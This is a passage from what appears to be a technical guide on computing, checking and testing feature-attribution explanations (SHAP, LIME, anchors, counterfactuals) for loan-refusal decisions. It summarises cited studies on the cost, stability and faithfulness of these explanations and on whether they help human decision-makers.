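TreeSHAP computes each leaf's contribution to the expected score by multiplying the leaf's score by one number for each feature on the path to it. If the feature is known, the number is 1 when the applicant meets the condition at that split and 0 otherwise. If the feature is unknown, the number is the share of training cases at that split that took the branch, which is always ½ here.

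The leaf for people with a job and no savings contributes 0.4 × ½ × ½ = 0.1 when nothing is known about the refused applicant, 0.2 when one of the two facts is known, and 0.4 when both are. Each fact adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so each gets the average, 0.15, from this leaf.

| Leaf of the first tree | Score | Job | No savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| no job | 0.2 | −0.10 | 0 |
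| job, no savings | 0.4 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| job and savings | 0.8 | +0.10 | −0.30 |
| **Total** | | **+0.15** | **−0.15** |

The second tree gives the default its −0.05 in the same way.

Features that aren't on the path get nothing from a leaf. In a tree of depth six, at most six features matter to any leaf, even if the model has 500. TreeSHAP doesn't list the coalitions of those six either. Shapley's weights depend only on a coalition's size, so the program keeps one running total per size as it moves down the tree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the time for one case as proportional to

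T × L × D²

where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in each and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of six, that is about 2.3 million steps. KernelSHAP's 102,400 calls would put the same model through about 614 million yes/no tests.

In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) report that the usual program took 7.8 seconds to explain income predictions for 1,000 people from a model with 1,000 deep trees. Their own version took 1.3 seconds on the same processor and 0.6 seconds on a GPU. Across 12 models, the speedup without a GPU ranged from almost none to a factor of 10.6. XGBoost now includes the CPU version of their code.

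Faster computation can be less accurate. Wettenstein and colleagues found that rounding errors made the usual program unstable on trees deeper than 32 levels. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports that a fast variant called Linear TreeSHAP missed the correct total by about 10 on trees with 10,000 leaves. Adding up the values is a useful check here because, unlike KernelSHAP, these programs don't force the total to be correct.

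All these timings are for path-dependent filling, which uses the shares stored in the tree. TreeSHAP computes exact values under that rule, but the rule only approximates conditional filling when features are related. Wettenstein and colleagues also warn that two trees that give everyone the same score can get different path-dependent explanations, which is another reason to use independent filling in a refusal letter.

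Independent filling used to be far slower because programs compared every case with every background row. In *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, Nadel and Wettenstein (2025) tested it on network-security data with 3 million cases and 5 million background rows. They estimated that the standard SHAP package would need eight years, while their program, WOODELF, took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a GPU. WOODELF counts how many background rows share each pattern of turns on the way to a leaf, then handles each pattern once. The number of patterns grows exponentially with tree depth, so older programs may be faster for very deep trees. They may also be faster for small datasets.

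Nadel and Wettenstein also point out that the standard package uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset. An analyst who supplies 10,000 rows sorted from earliest to latest would unknowingly compare every applicant with only the 100 earliest.

### Spending less on other models

For a neural network, choosing the coalitions better improves the estimates with little extra computation. With 20 features, KernelSHAP draws coalitions of one feature about five times as often as coalitions of ten. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which draws every size equally often. Its error was about half that of the standard package's KernelSHAP, and the number of coalitions it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The values are still estimates, and the paper's guarantee covers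 the error over all features together, so a small value can be wrong by a large percentage.

Choosing the background rows more carefully also reduces computation. With random rows, getting the error down to 10% typically takes about 100 rows, and getting it down to 1% takes about 10,000. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) instead pick a small set of rows that resembles the whole dataset as closely as possible. This often gave the same error with a half to a third of the model calls, and it takes three extra lines of code. It helps less when people read only the top few features, because Hwang and colleagues found that the rankings still varied between runs about as much as with random rows.

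A trained explainer does most of the computation in advance. KernelSHAP fits a new regression for every case, whereas *FastSHAP* (2021) uses the same regression problem to train one network that estimates the values for any case. Each explanation then needs only one pass through that network. This makes sense for millions of cases, but for a few hundred, training may take more computation than it saves. The network is also a second black box, so the lender has to check its explanations against slower calculations and retrain it whenever the original model changes.

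A lender may only want to know why its average score fell last month, rather than why each applicant got their score. SHAPSHIFT, by Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), attributes such a change to shifts in the mix of applicants, for example a smaller share with jobs. It took 1.13 seconds for a forest of 100 small trees predicting whether tumours were malignant. The method uses the tree that best accounts for the change. In this test, that tree left 0.4% of the change unexplained, while the worst tree left 31.2%.

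### A budget for every decision or on request

Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a year with a 20-feature neural network as fast as the model Hwang and colleagues timed. The lender runs KernelSHAP five times per case, and 500 applicants ask for an explanation. Assume a GPU costs €2 an hour and staff cost €40 an hour. A loan officer spends 30 seconds on each explanation, about as long as students in the Anchors experiment spent on each prediction with LIME.

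| | Explain and read all | Explain all, read on request | Explain and read on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 5.12 billion | 5.12 billion | 256 million |
| GPU hours | 133 | 133 | 7 |
| GPU cost | €267 | €267 | €13 |
| Reading cost | €3,333 | €167 | €167 |
| **Total** | **€3,600** | **€434** | **€180** |

If staff read every explanation, their reading time costs more than ten times as much as the computing. Staff may also need training, as the heart-failure clinicians' trouble with SHAP values suggests. A one-hour lesson for 20 loan officers would cost €800, three times the largest GPU bill in the table. Engineering could cost even more, especially if the explainer is a model that must itself be trained.

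The model's speed can change whether it is better to explain every decision or only those for which someone requests an explanation. With boosted trees, TreeSHAP could explain the decisions for all 10,000 applicants in a minute or two, so there is little reason to wait for requests. If the model were a thousand times slower than the one in the table, GPU time would cost about €267,000 to explain all the decisions and €13,000 to explain them only on request.

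The law allows lenders to explain decisions on request. The GDPR's right of access applies when a person asks, and a US lender may tell refused applicants that they can ask for the reasons. But a lender that waits for requests has to keep each old version of the model, the applicant's data and the background rows, because the current model can't explain a decision made by last year's. Storing finished explanations is easier, since five runs of 20 values take up less than a kilobyte and a whole year's explanations take up under 10 MB.

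A lender that explains only on request also learns nothing about the applicants who don't ask. Explaining another 500 cases chosen at random would add €13 in GPU time and €167 in reading time, and could reveal a fault that affects many of them.

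## Checking an explanation before relying on it

Before a lender puts an explanation in a refusal letter, it can run the method again, compare the result with another method's, and test whether the model behaves as the explanation implies. The rerun comes first because, if two runs of the same method disagree, a comparison with another method will partly reflect noise.

### Run it again

The German loan applicant whose top three features changed completely between two SHAP runs came from a larger experiment by Hwang and colleagues, who trained five kinds of model on each of two small and two large datasets. The models ranged from a single decision tree to an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tables. The researchers used separate random seeds for training the model and for drawing SHAP's background rows. They changed one seed while holding the other fixed, so they could compare the variation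 from the model with the variation from SHAP.

They explained each case five times with 100 background rows, which gave ten pairs of runs to compare. The table shows the results for the FT-Transformer when only SHAP's seed changed.

| Dataset | People | Features | Pairs with different top threes | Pairs with different leading features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
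| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not given |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Hwang and colleagues counted two sets of top three features as different only if they differed by more than a baseline, made by slightly shuffling a common ranking. The baseline was lower than the smallest possible difference, so the percentages measure how often at least one of the three features changed. On the two small datasets, the leading feature was nearly always the same. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the five runs disagreed on the leading feature for about two-thirds of borrowers.

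A more common measure, the distance between two runs' lists of SHAP values, would not have shown these changes in order. When Hwang and colleagues used it, almost no pair of runs exceeded the baseline for that measure. The values had moved only slightly, but many were so close together that a slight movement changed their order. The lender should check the order because that is what an applicant usually sees.

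For example, in the loan model, the refused applicant's job and lack of savings have exact SHAP values of +0.15 and −0.15. Suppose the lender estimates them from ten background rows. If two of the ten people have neither a job nor savings, two have only savings, two have only a job and four have both, the estimates are +0.12 and −0.20. If those groups instead have three, three, two and two people, the estimates are +0.18 and −0.14. The top-ranked feature changes from savings to the job, although no estimate is off by more than 0.05.

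Using more background rows makes the top three features more consistent. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 rows instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with different top threes from 49% to 19%, but required 16 times as many model calls. No number of rows can settle an exact tie, so the lender should report tied features together.

Summarising the background data with K-means made the explanations almost identical from run to run. But for a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those found with the full training data in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when random rows were used as the background. (The decision tree gives the cleanest comparison because some of the neural networks' full-data runs produced slightly different outputs.) A lender that checked only for repeatability would have chosen K-means, even though its results were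 further from those for the full data.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs instead of one. Their report on the German applicant, whom the model gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, looks like this:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
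| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

No feature made the top three in at least four runs, so the lender has no good grounds for calling any of them a principal reason. This applicant is an extreme case, since the typical applicant in the same data had three features that did.

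Five runs are also too few to judge a borderline feature reliably. A feature that ranks in the top three in only 60% of runs still has about a one-in-three chance of ranking there in at least four runs out of five.

Rerunning an exact method such as TreeSHAP is not a useful check, because it always gives the same explanation. The analyst can instead draw a different background sample and see whether the explanation changes. Different runs of Anchors or a counterfactual search may return different explanations that are all valid, so the analyst should check each one against the model before treating the difference as an error.

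### Compare it with another method

The variation between reruns is also the right baseline for comparing methods or settings. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) first measures how much each explanation differs when rerun with different random seeds. It then calls a change large only if the change exceeds 95% of those differences.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods weren't comparable, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures of agreement between explanations.

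The table shows the measures for two explanations of the applicant's refusal. LIME with its default kernel gives +0.37 for the job, −0.23 for the lack of savings and −0.10 for the default. SHAP with approved applicants as the background gives 0, −0.40 and −0.05 for the same three features. The first four measures use the top two features.

| Measure | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of top features found in both lists | ½ |
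| Rank agreement | share in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | share in both lists with the same sign | ½ |
| Signed rank agreement | share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | similarity of the full orders, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of feature pairs in the same order | ⅓ |

Both methods worked correctly despite these poor results. With a wide kernel, LIME's explanation mostly reflects average effects across all kinds of applicant, while SHAP here compares the applicant only with people who got the loan.

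Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on photographs divided into patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

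The researchers also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When they rejected neither explanation outright, they chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and its popularity seems to have influenced them.

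*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers a better procedure. The analyst first checks that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then that they treat absent features the same way and compare the input with the same background. Next, the analyst runs each method with more samples to see how much of the gap between their results is sampling error. The methods really disagree only if a gap remains after these checks.

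If KernelSHAP and exact SHAP values differ with the same background data and method of filling in omitted features, the difference is an error, because KernelSHAP estimates the exact values. When SHAP and a counterfactual differ, usually neither is wrong, because SHAP gives each feature's share of the score, while a counterfactual gives a change that would reverse the decision. The lender then has to decide which of the two the applicant needs.

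Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence when the methods calculate the same thing. On German credit data, *XALIGN* (2026) found that TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME gave similar patterns for features such as loan duration and credit amount. It treats this as evidence, though not proof, that the patterns are more than a product of one technique, and doesn't claim that it proves them correct. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so agreement between those two mainly shows that the values were calculated correctly.

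A method's explanations can also be consistent across models but wrong. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to sets of similar models. LIME tended to rank the same feature first for every model, while SHAP's leading features varied more. The models may really rely on the same feature, or LIME may miss differences between them. In a separate check of how the models responded to feature changes, about 14% of the model pairs tested were inconsistent with the explanations, for both methods.

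### Test it against the model

If an explanation has found the features that matter, changing those features should change the output more than changing other features. A deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from an empty input and adds the highest-ranked features first. The analyst should repeat either test with the features in random order, because the result means little if a random order produces a similar one.

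The result depends on which output the test measures. For the refused applicant, removing the job lowers the score from 0.3 to 0.1, while adding savings raises it to 0.7. LIME's explanation, which puts the job first, therefore does better if the test measures how far the score falls, while SHAP's, which puts savings first, does better if the test measures whether the refusal is reversed.

The result of a deletion test also depends on what replaces the deleted feature. If the test sets savings to its average value of ½, the loan formula gives exactly 0.5 and the lender approves the applicant. But a real applicant either has savings or doesn't, so this result doesn't show how the lender treats applicants.

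In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran deletion tests on more than 15 explanation methods, using over 2,000 photographs and replacing the deleted pixels with fills such as black, average colours and noise. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the fill, so anyone who wanted a particular method to win could have picked a fill that favoured it.

They proved that this happens even with linear models. Suppose the score is 2a + b, and an input has a = 1 and b = 5. If the test deletes a feature by setting it to zero, deleting a lowers the score by 2 and deleting b lowers it by 5, so the best explanation puts b first. If the test instead adds the same amount of noise to either feature, a changes the score twice as much as b, so the best explanation puts a first.

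Insertion tests gave steadier rankings, but this was because about 80% of an insertion score built up while the images were still very unlike real photographs. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two attempts to fix deletion tests. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the top features from the whole dataset and trains a new model on the result, so the model is both trained and tested on inputs with gaps. ROAD fills the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining, because the shape of a gap can itself reveal the class.

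Retraining a model without the feature cited in a refusal letter is a poor way to check the letter, because it tests a different model. If the lender's data recorded savings in two columns and the current model used only one, a model retrained without that column would use the other and lose no accuracy. Anyone relying on the test would then wrongly conclude that savings didn't matter.

Even a perfect deletion score is based only on the network's inputs and outputs. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) points out that a network may use different internal computations for the altered image than for the original.

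Other tests ask whether an explanation is enough to determine the prediction. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures:

- Sufficiency is the share of cases fitting the explanation that get the same prediction. For an anchor, this is the rule's precision.
- Consistency is the share of cases given the same explanation that get the same prediction.

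Both depend on the population. In the earlier example of a lender that also accepts guarantors, "no savings" has a sufficiency of 98% because 2% of people without savings have a guarantor. In a region where 20% do, the same rule for the same model has a sufficiency of only 80%. The lender should therefore measure sufficiency again when it enters a new market.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP is perfectly consistent, meaning that cases with the same explanation get the same output, because its values and the starting average add up to that output. Consistency is easy to achieve, since an explanation that just repeated the score would also be consistent. They also show that nobody can verify consistency from examples if almost every applicant gets a unique explanation, because there are too few matching cases to compare.

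### Test the method where the truth is known

Researchers can calculate the right explanation in advance for an artificial problem. Katakam (2026, *AGOP-IxG*) built three such problems with 20 features, most of them irrelevant, and trained neural networks on them. The table shows the average rank correlation between each method's explanations and the right ones.

| Problem | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
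| Linear | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Nonlinear, few relevant features | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Interactions | 0.23 | 0.47 |

LIME's fall is expected because it fits a straight line. The drop for both methods on the last problem suggests that interactions are a serious source of error. The absolute scores understate the quality of the explanations. In the linear problem, 15 features have a true importance of exactly zero, so an explanation that ordered the other five perfectly would still score only about 0.76 unless it also gave those 15 equal values.

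The benchmark also favours some methods. On the two harder problems, Katakam defines the correct answer as each feature's value multiplied by the slope of the true formula, which isn't what SHAP or LIME calculates. Katakam's proposed method starts from the same kind of product, and it came first on this measure in all three problems.

The network may also not have learned the true formula, so *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) runs each test twice, once on the true formula and once on a model trained on data from that formula. Errors in the first test come from the explanation method, and any additional errors in the second come at least partly from the model.

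Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, show most clearly that there may be no single truth to test against. They used Lorenz-63, a set of three equations for a simplified, chaotic flow of fluid, and trained a network to forecast its three variables a short time ahead. The forecasts were almost perfect, with an R² of 0.9999. From the equations alone, they calculated a separate reference for each of three families of method:

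- methods that report the slope of the output at the input
- methods that multiply the slope by the input's value
- methods, including SHAP, that compare the input with a chosen baseline

The sizes of the attributions had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference for the same family, apart from one variant, but only 0.19 to 0.33 with a reference for a different family. A researcher who used the wrong reference would have concluded that a sound method had failed. Agreement on signs depended less on the choice of reference, falling from 90% to 100% with the right one to 65% to 76% with the wrong one.

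The explanations could match the physics least where the forecasts were most accurate. In the calm parts of the system, small errors don't grow, so a network can forecast well without learning how the variables affect each other. The network had only three inputs, so Higgs and colleagues could calculate SHAP values exactly, and much of the mismatch presumably comes from the network. The study did not test LIME, Anchors or counterfactuals.

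### Why no single score is enough

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular faithfulness scores correlated only weakly with one another and that the best method on one score was often the worst on another. Such disagreement is unsurprising because each score depends on the output, replacement and population chosen.

Explanation methods do well on tests of the properties they are designed to produce. SHAP values add up to the right total because the calculation forces them to. Anchors have high precision because the search rejects low-precision rules, and a counterfactual reverses the decision because the search looks for a case that does. A useful test therefore checks something the method didn't optimise, such as an anchor's precision on real applicants whose data the search didn't use.

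The lender can choose a check based on what its letter claims. If the letter says that savings would have changed the decision, the lender can test this with one query to the model. If the letter ranks several reasons, the lender can run a deletion test with two realistic replacements and see whether the ranking beats a random order under both. Another easy check is to replace the model's learned parameters with random ones. If the explanation stays much the same, it can't be describing what the model learned, but it may still be wrong even if it changes.

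### Why some cases are harder than others

The main source of variation in explanations depends on the amount of data. On the two small datasets, Hwang and colleagues generally found that retraining the model changed explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On the two large datasets, rerunning SHAP changed explanations more. For a refusal letter, only the variation from rerunning SHAP matters.

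Explanations vary more between runs when the data has many features. On heart-rhythm data with 278 features, the top three features differed in about 80% of pairs of SHAP runs, and the top feature differed in more than a third.

Correlated features make it harder to tell which one to credit for a prediction. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that, with conditional filling, correlation makes each SHAP value depend on the other features too, even in a linear model. An analyst can treat two nearly identical features as one.

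Explanations also depend on the type of model. Krishna and colleagues found that methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a logistic regression. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) used only SHAP to compare models that made the same predictions, and identified the type of model as a cause of differences between their explanations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) uses such evidence, including poor reproducibility across networks in medical imaging, to argue that a method can be called stable only for a specified model. A lender should therefore run these checks on its own model instead of relying on a published benchmark.

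A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared the stability of explanations for confident predictions (probability below 10% or above 90%) and uncertain ones (40% to 60%). Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several types of model had less stable explanations for the confident ones. This may be because the SHAP values for those confident predictions were all small and close together, so a small sampling error could reorder them.

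A model's owner can also deliberately make its explanations misleading.

### What to report

The list below is shorter than the ten-item checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and also works for anchors and counterfactuals. The right-hand column gives example entries for a SHAP explanation of the refused applicant's prediction. For a sampled explanation, the row on reruns should give the number of runs and how often each top feature kept its rank.

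| What to report | For the refused applicant |
|---|---|
| Model version and output | the model in use on the day of the decision; the score of 0.3, where approval needs 0.5 |
| Method and settings | exact SHAP values, approved applicants as background, independent filling |
| Result | no savings −0.40, past default −0.05, job 0 |
| Variation between reruns | none, because the calculation is exact |
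| Comparison with other methods | the anchor and the counterfactual also point to savings; default LIME puts the job first because it averages over more kinds of applicant |
| Test on the model | gaining savings raises the score to 0.7; clearing only the default raises it to 0.4 |
| Known limits | savings raise the score only for someone with a job, so the result would not hold if the applicant lost theirs |

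## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can pass every check in the previous section and still make no difference to the loan officer who reads it. To find out whether it improves decisions, the lender has to run an experiment with people.

### Comparing with the prediction alone

Suppose loan officers judge 65% of past cases correctly on their own, 73% when they see the model's prediction, and 74% when they also see a SHAP chart. A lender that compared only the first and last groups would see a 9-point gain from its "explainable" system, although 8 of those points come from the prediction. The test therefore needs a group that sees the prediction without an explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an early experiment, compared all three conditions. Seeing predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but explanations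 gave no specific further benefit.

The test also has to measure decisions directly, because people can like an explanation, or understand the model better after reading it, without making better decisions. The heart-failure clinicians' rankings measured which explanations they liked. The 26-person Anchors study measured understanding, since the students had to predict the model's output rather than the right answer. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a language model rewrote SHAP and counterfactual explanations as stories. People found the stories more convincing than the originals in at least 90% of cases. The SHAP stories also greatly improved people's understanding of the model's reasoning, but didn't change whether they agreed with the model.

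### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. Reliance is appropriate when a person can tell the two apart and acts on the difference. As Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, final decisions alone don't reveal this, because an officer who agrees with the model might have made the same decision without it. Most of the 22 studies they reviewed therefore recorded a first decision before showing the advice. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

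- Of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was correct, how often did the person switch?
- Of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, how often did the person resist it?

Accuracy can rise even while people get worse at spotting the model's errors. Suppose the model is right in 80% of cases and an experiment gives these results:

| | Prediction alone | With explanation |
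|---|---|---|
| Officers follow correct advice | 85% | 90% |
| Officers follow wrong advice | 50% | 65% |
| Officers' final decisions are correct | 78% | 79% |

The explanation has made the officers follow the model more often, which raises their accuracy because the model is usually right. But an officer who followed the model every time would be right in 80% of cases. If the lender employs officers to catch the model's mistakes, the explanation has made them worse at doing so.

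### What the pooled experiments show

The largest summary of such experiments is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 papers, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Each study had to include a control group, put each person in only one condition, show the explanation during the task, and score yes/no decisions against the correct answer. Haag excluded studies in which people predicted the model's output.

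The effects below are in standard deviations. If officers' individual accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 would be about 5 points and an effect of 0.09 about 1 point.

| Prediction and explanation, compared with | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| no help (4,589 people) | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| prediction alone (7,706 people) | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
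| prediction alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| prediction alone, some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| prediction alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. The small extra gain from explanations is also doubtful, because it is largest in the least reliable studies. Common weaknesses were poor reporting of how researchers assigned people to groups and removing participants afterwards. Without the studies at high risk of bias, the effect falls to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero.

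Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Compared with the prediction alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions such as SHAP, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for a group that combined counterfactuals and anchors. But the interval for this group runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation has no systematic effect is therefore a little too strong.

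These results agree with earlier ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which drew on only nine papers, found no effect of explanations beyond that of predictions. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), a shorter analysis of 14 papers, also estimated the effect at 0.09, but with an interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The newer estimate is statistically significant because it draws on more data, not because it is larger.

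A single experiment of ordinary size is unlikely to detect an effect this small. A comparison of two groups would need about 1,900 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting it. With 50 people per group, the effect would have to be about six times as large for the same chance. A finding of "no significant difference" in one ordinary-sized experiment therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

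### How many papers test explanations on people

Most papers on explanation methods may include no test with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI, of which 253 had a title or abstract containing a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read those 253, and 128 of them, or 0.7% of all the papers found, reported some kind of study with people.

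The true number is certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues didn't read the other 18,001 papers. Their search terms also left out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment. They argue that even if they had missed nine in ten such papers, the share would only be 7%. But they also cite a survey that found evaluations with users in about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences. The two figures describe different sets of papers, and many of the 18,254 may not have proposed a new explanation method.

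The count also doesn't show how many explanations helped, or even how many researchers measured participants' decisions. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't state how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many papers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

### Comparing explanations for the same decisions

Cau and Spano (2025) tested SHAP, Anchors and counterfactuals on the same loan applications in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They divided 288 people recruited online into six groups. One group got no help, and another saw a random forest's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four saw the same information along with either a SHAP chart, an anchor rule, three counterfactuals from DiCE, or three similar past applications. After eight practice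 cases, each person decided eight more and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

Cau and Spano had expected SHAP to produce the most accurate decisions, but no explanation passed the threshold they had set in advance (p < 0.01). Counterfactuals came closest (p = 0.015) and looked better in follow-up analyses, although people found them harder to understand than SHAP. The abstract states that counterfactuals improved accuracy, which is more than the planned test supports. That test also used the group with no help as its baseline, so even a clear result wouldn't have isolated the effect of the explanation.

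The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. The table shows how often people followed the advice, averaged over the cases of each kind.

| | Model confident | Model not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Advice correct | 88% | 57% |
| Advice wrong | 79% | 72% |

People followed wrong advice shown with high confidence more often than correct advice shown with low confidence. The exact figures depend heavily on the choice of the eight cases, since only one combined wrong advice with low confidence. Still, a lender that shows loan officers a confidence figure should test that figure as carefully as the explanation.

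Marusich and colleagues tested explanations written by a language model, GPT-4o, which also made the predictions. They asked 320 people to judge whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone. The increase was smaller and not clearly significant for persuasive explanations, and people may have found the most extreme ones unconvincing.

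In exploratory analyses, much of the increase in following the model came from cases where the model was wrong, which may explain why accuracy didn't improve. About 30% of people who saw the prediction alone or with a neutral explanation were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive explanation. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it gives no reason to make explanations more persuasive.

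### Whether people read the explanation

People may not read an explanation at all, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found by accident. In the experiments for *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, they asked people to predict whether students would drop out of university. Each person made a first decision, saw the model's suggestion, and then made a final decision. In one task, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those shown it missed it.

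The participants weren't necessarily careless. They were about as accurate as people in an earlier laboratory test, and in the task with the hidden instruction, the model's prediction matched everyone's first decision. In general, people spent only about half as long on the final decision when the prediction matched their first decision as when it didn't. An explanation is therefore unlikely to help an officer catch an error that the model also makes.

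When the model disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with a written explanation as with none, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both estimates are very uncertain. People with no experience of AI who saw written explanations switched almost as often when the model was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

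Spillner and colleagues tested written explanations and bar charts in a second round, after replacing the first round's scripted suggestions with a real model. Some of the difference between these formats and no explanation may therefore come from that change.

### Feedback and learning

A faithful explanation accurately describes what the model did, so it can look just as reasonable when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. To learn which explanations accompany errors, people need to find out afterwards whether the model was right.

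Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for signs of such learning in 74 published studies. They compared people working with a model against either the people or the model alone, whichever did better, which is a harder standard than Haag's. In studies with explanations but no feedback on the right answers, the combination fell short of this standard (effect −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the effect was +0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

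Only ten of the 74 studies gave any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so those ten may have differed from the rest in other ways. Marusich and colleagues told every participant after each decision whether it had been right, and explanations still didn't improve accuracy. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from.

Feedback is hard to provide in lending because an officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender could train officers on old loans and reveal each outcome right after the officer decides.

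### Where explanations helped

In the experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, professionals had to decide when to hand a task over to a model, and explanations helped. In the first, 149 German estate agents had to estimate the asking prices of four apartments. For each apartment, they chose whether to use their own estimate or the model's, which they couldn't see. Half the agents had first studied SHAP charts showing how the model's price depended on features such as living space and year of construction.

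| | Without SHAP charts | With SHAP charts |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' expected accuracy | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Agents' actual accuracy | 10.8% | 14.4% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 43.3 | 29.3 |

The charts didn't make the agents significantly better at pricing, but they made them less overconfident. As a result, agents handed over more cases and were better at choosing which ones. A second experiment, in which 200 finance professionals predicted loan repayments, supported the main findings. The effect appeared mainly when the charts showed that the model's reasoning differed from the person's.

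Explanations had also helped in the original LIME experiments, where people noticed that a classifier relied on snow or irrelevant words. In both settings, people used explanations to judge when to rely on a model, rather than to decide a single case the model had already decided. They could also compare the explanations with what they already knew. The estate agents knew the housing market, and anyone can see that snow doesn't distinguish a wolf from a dog.

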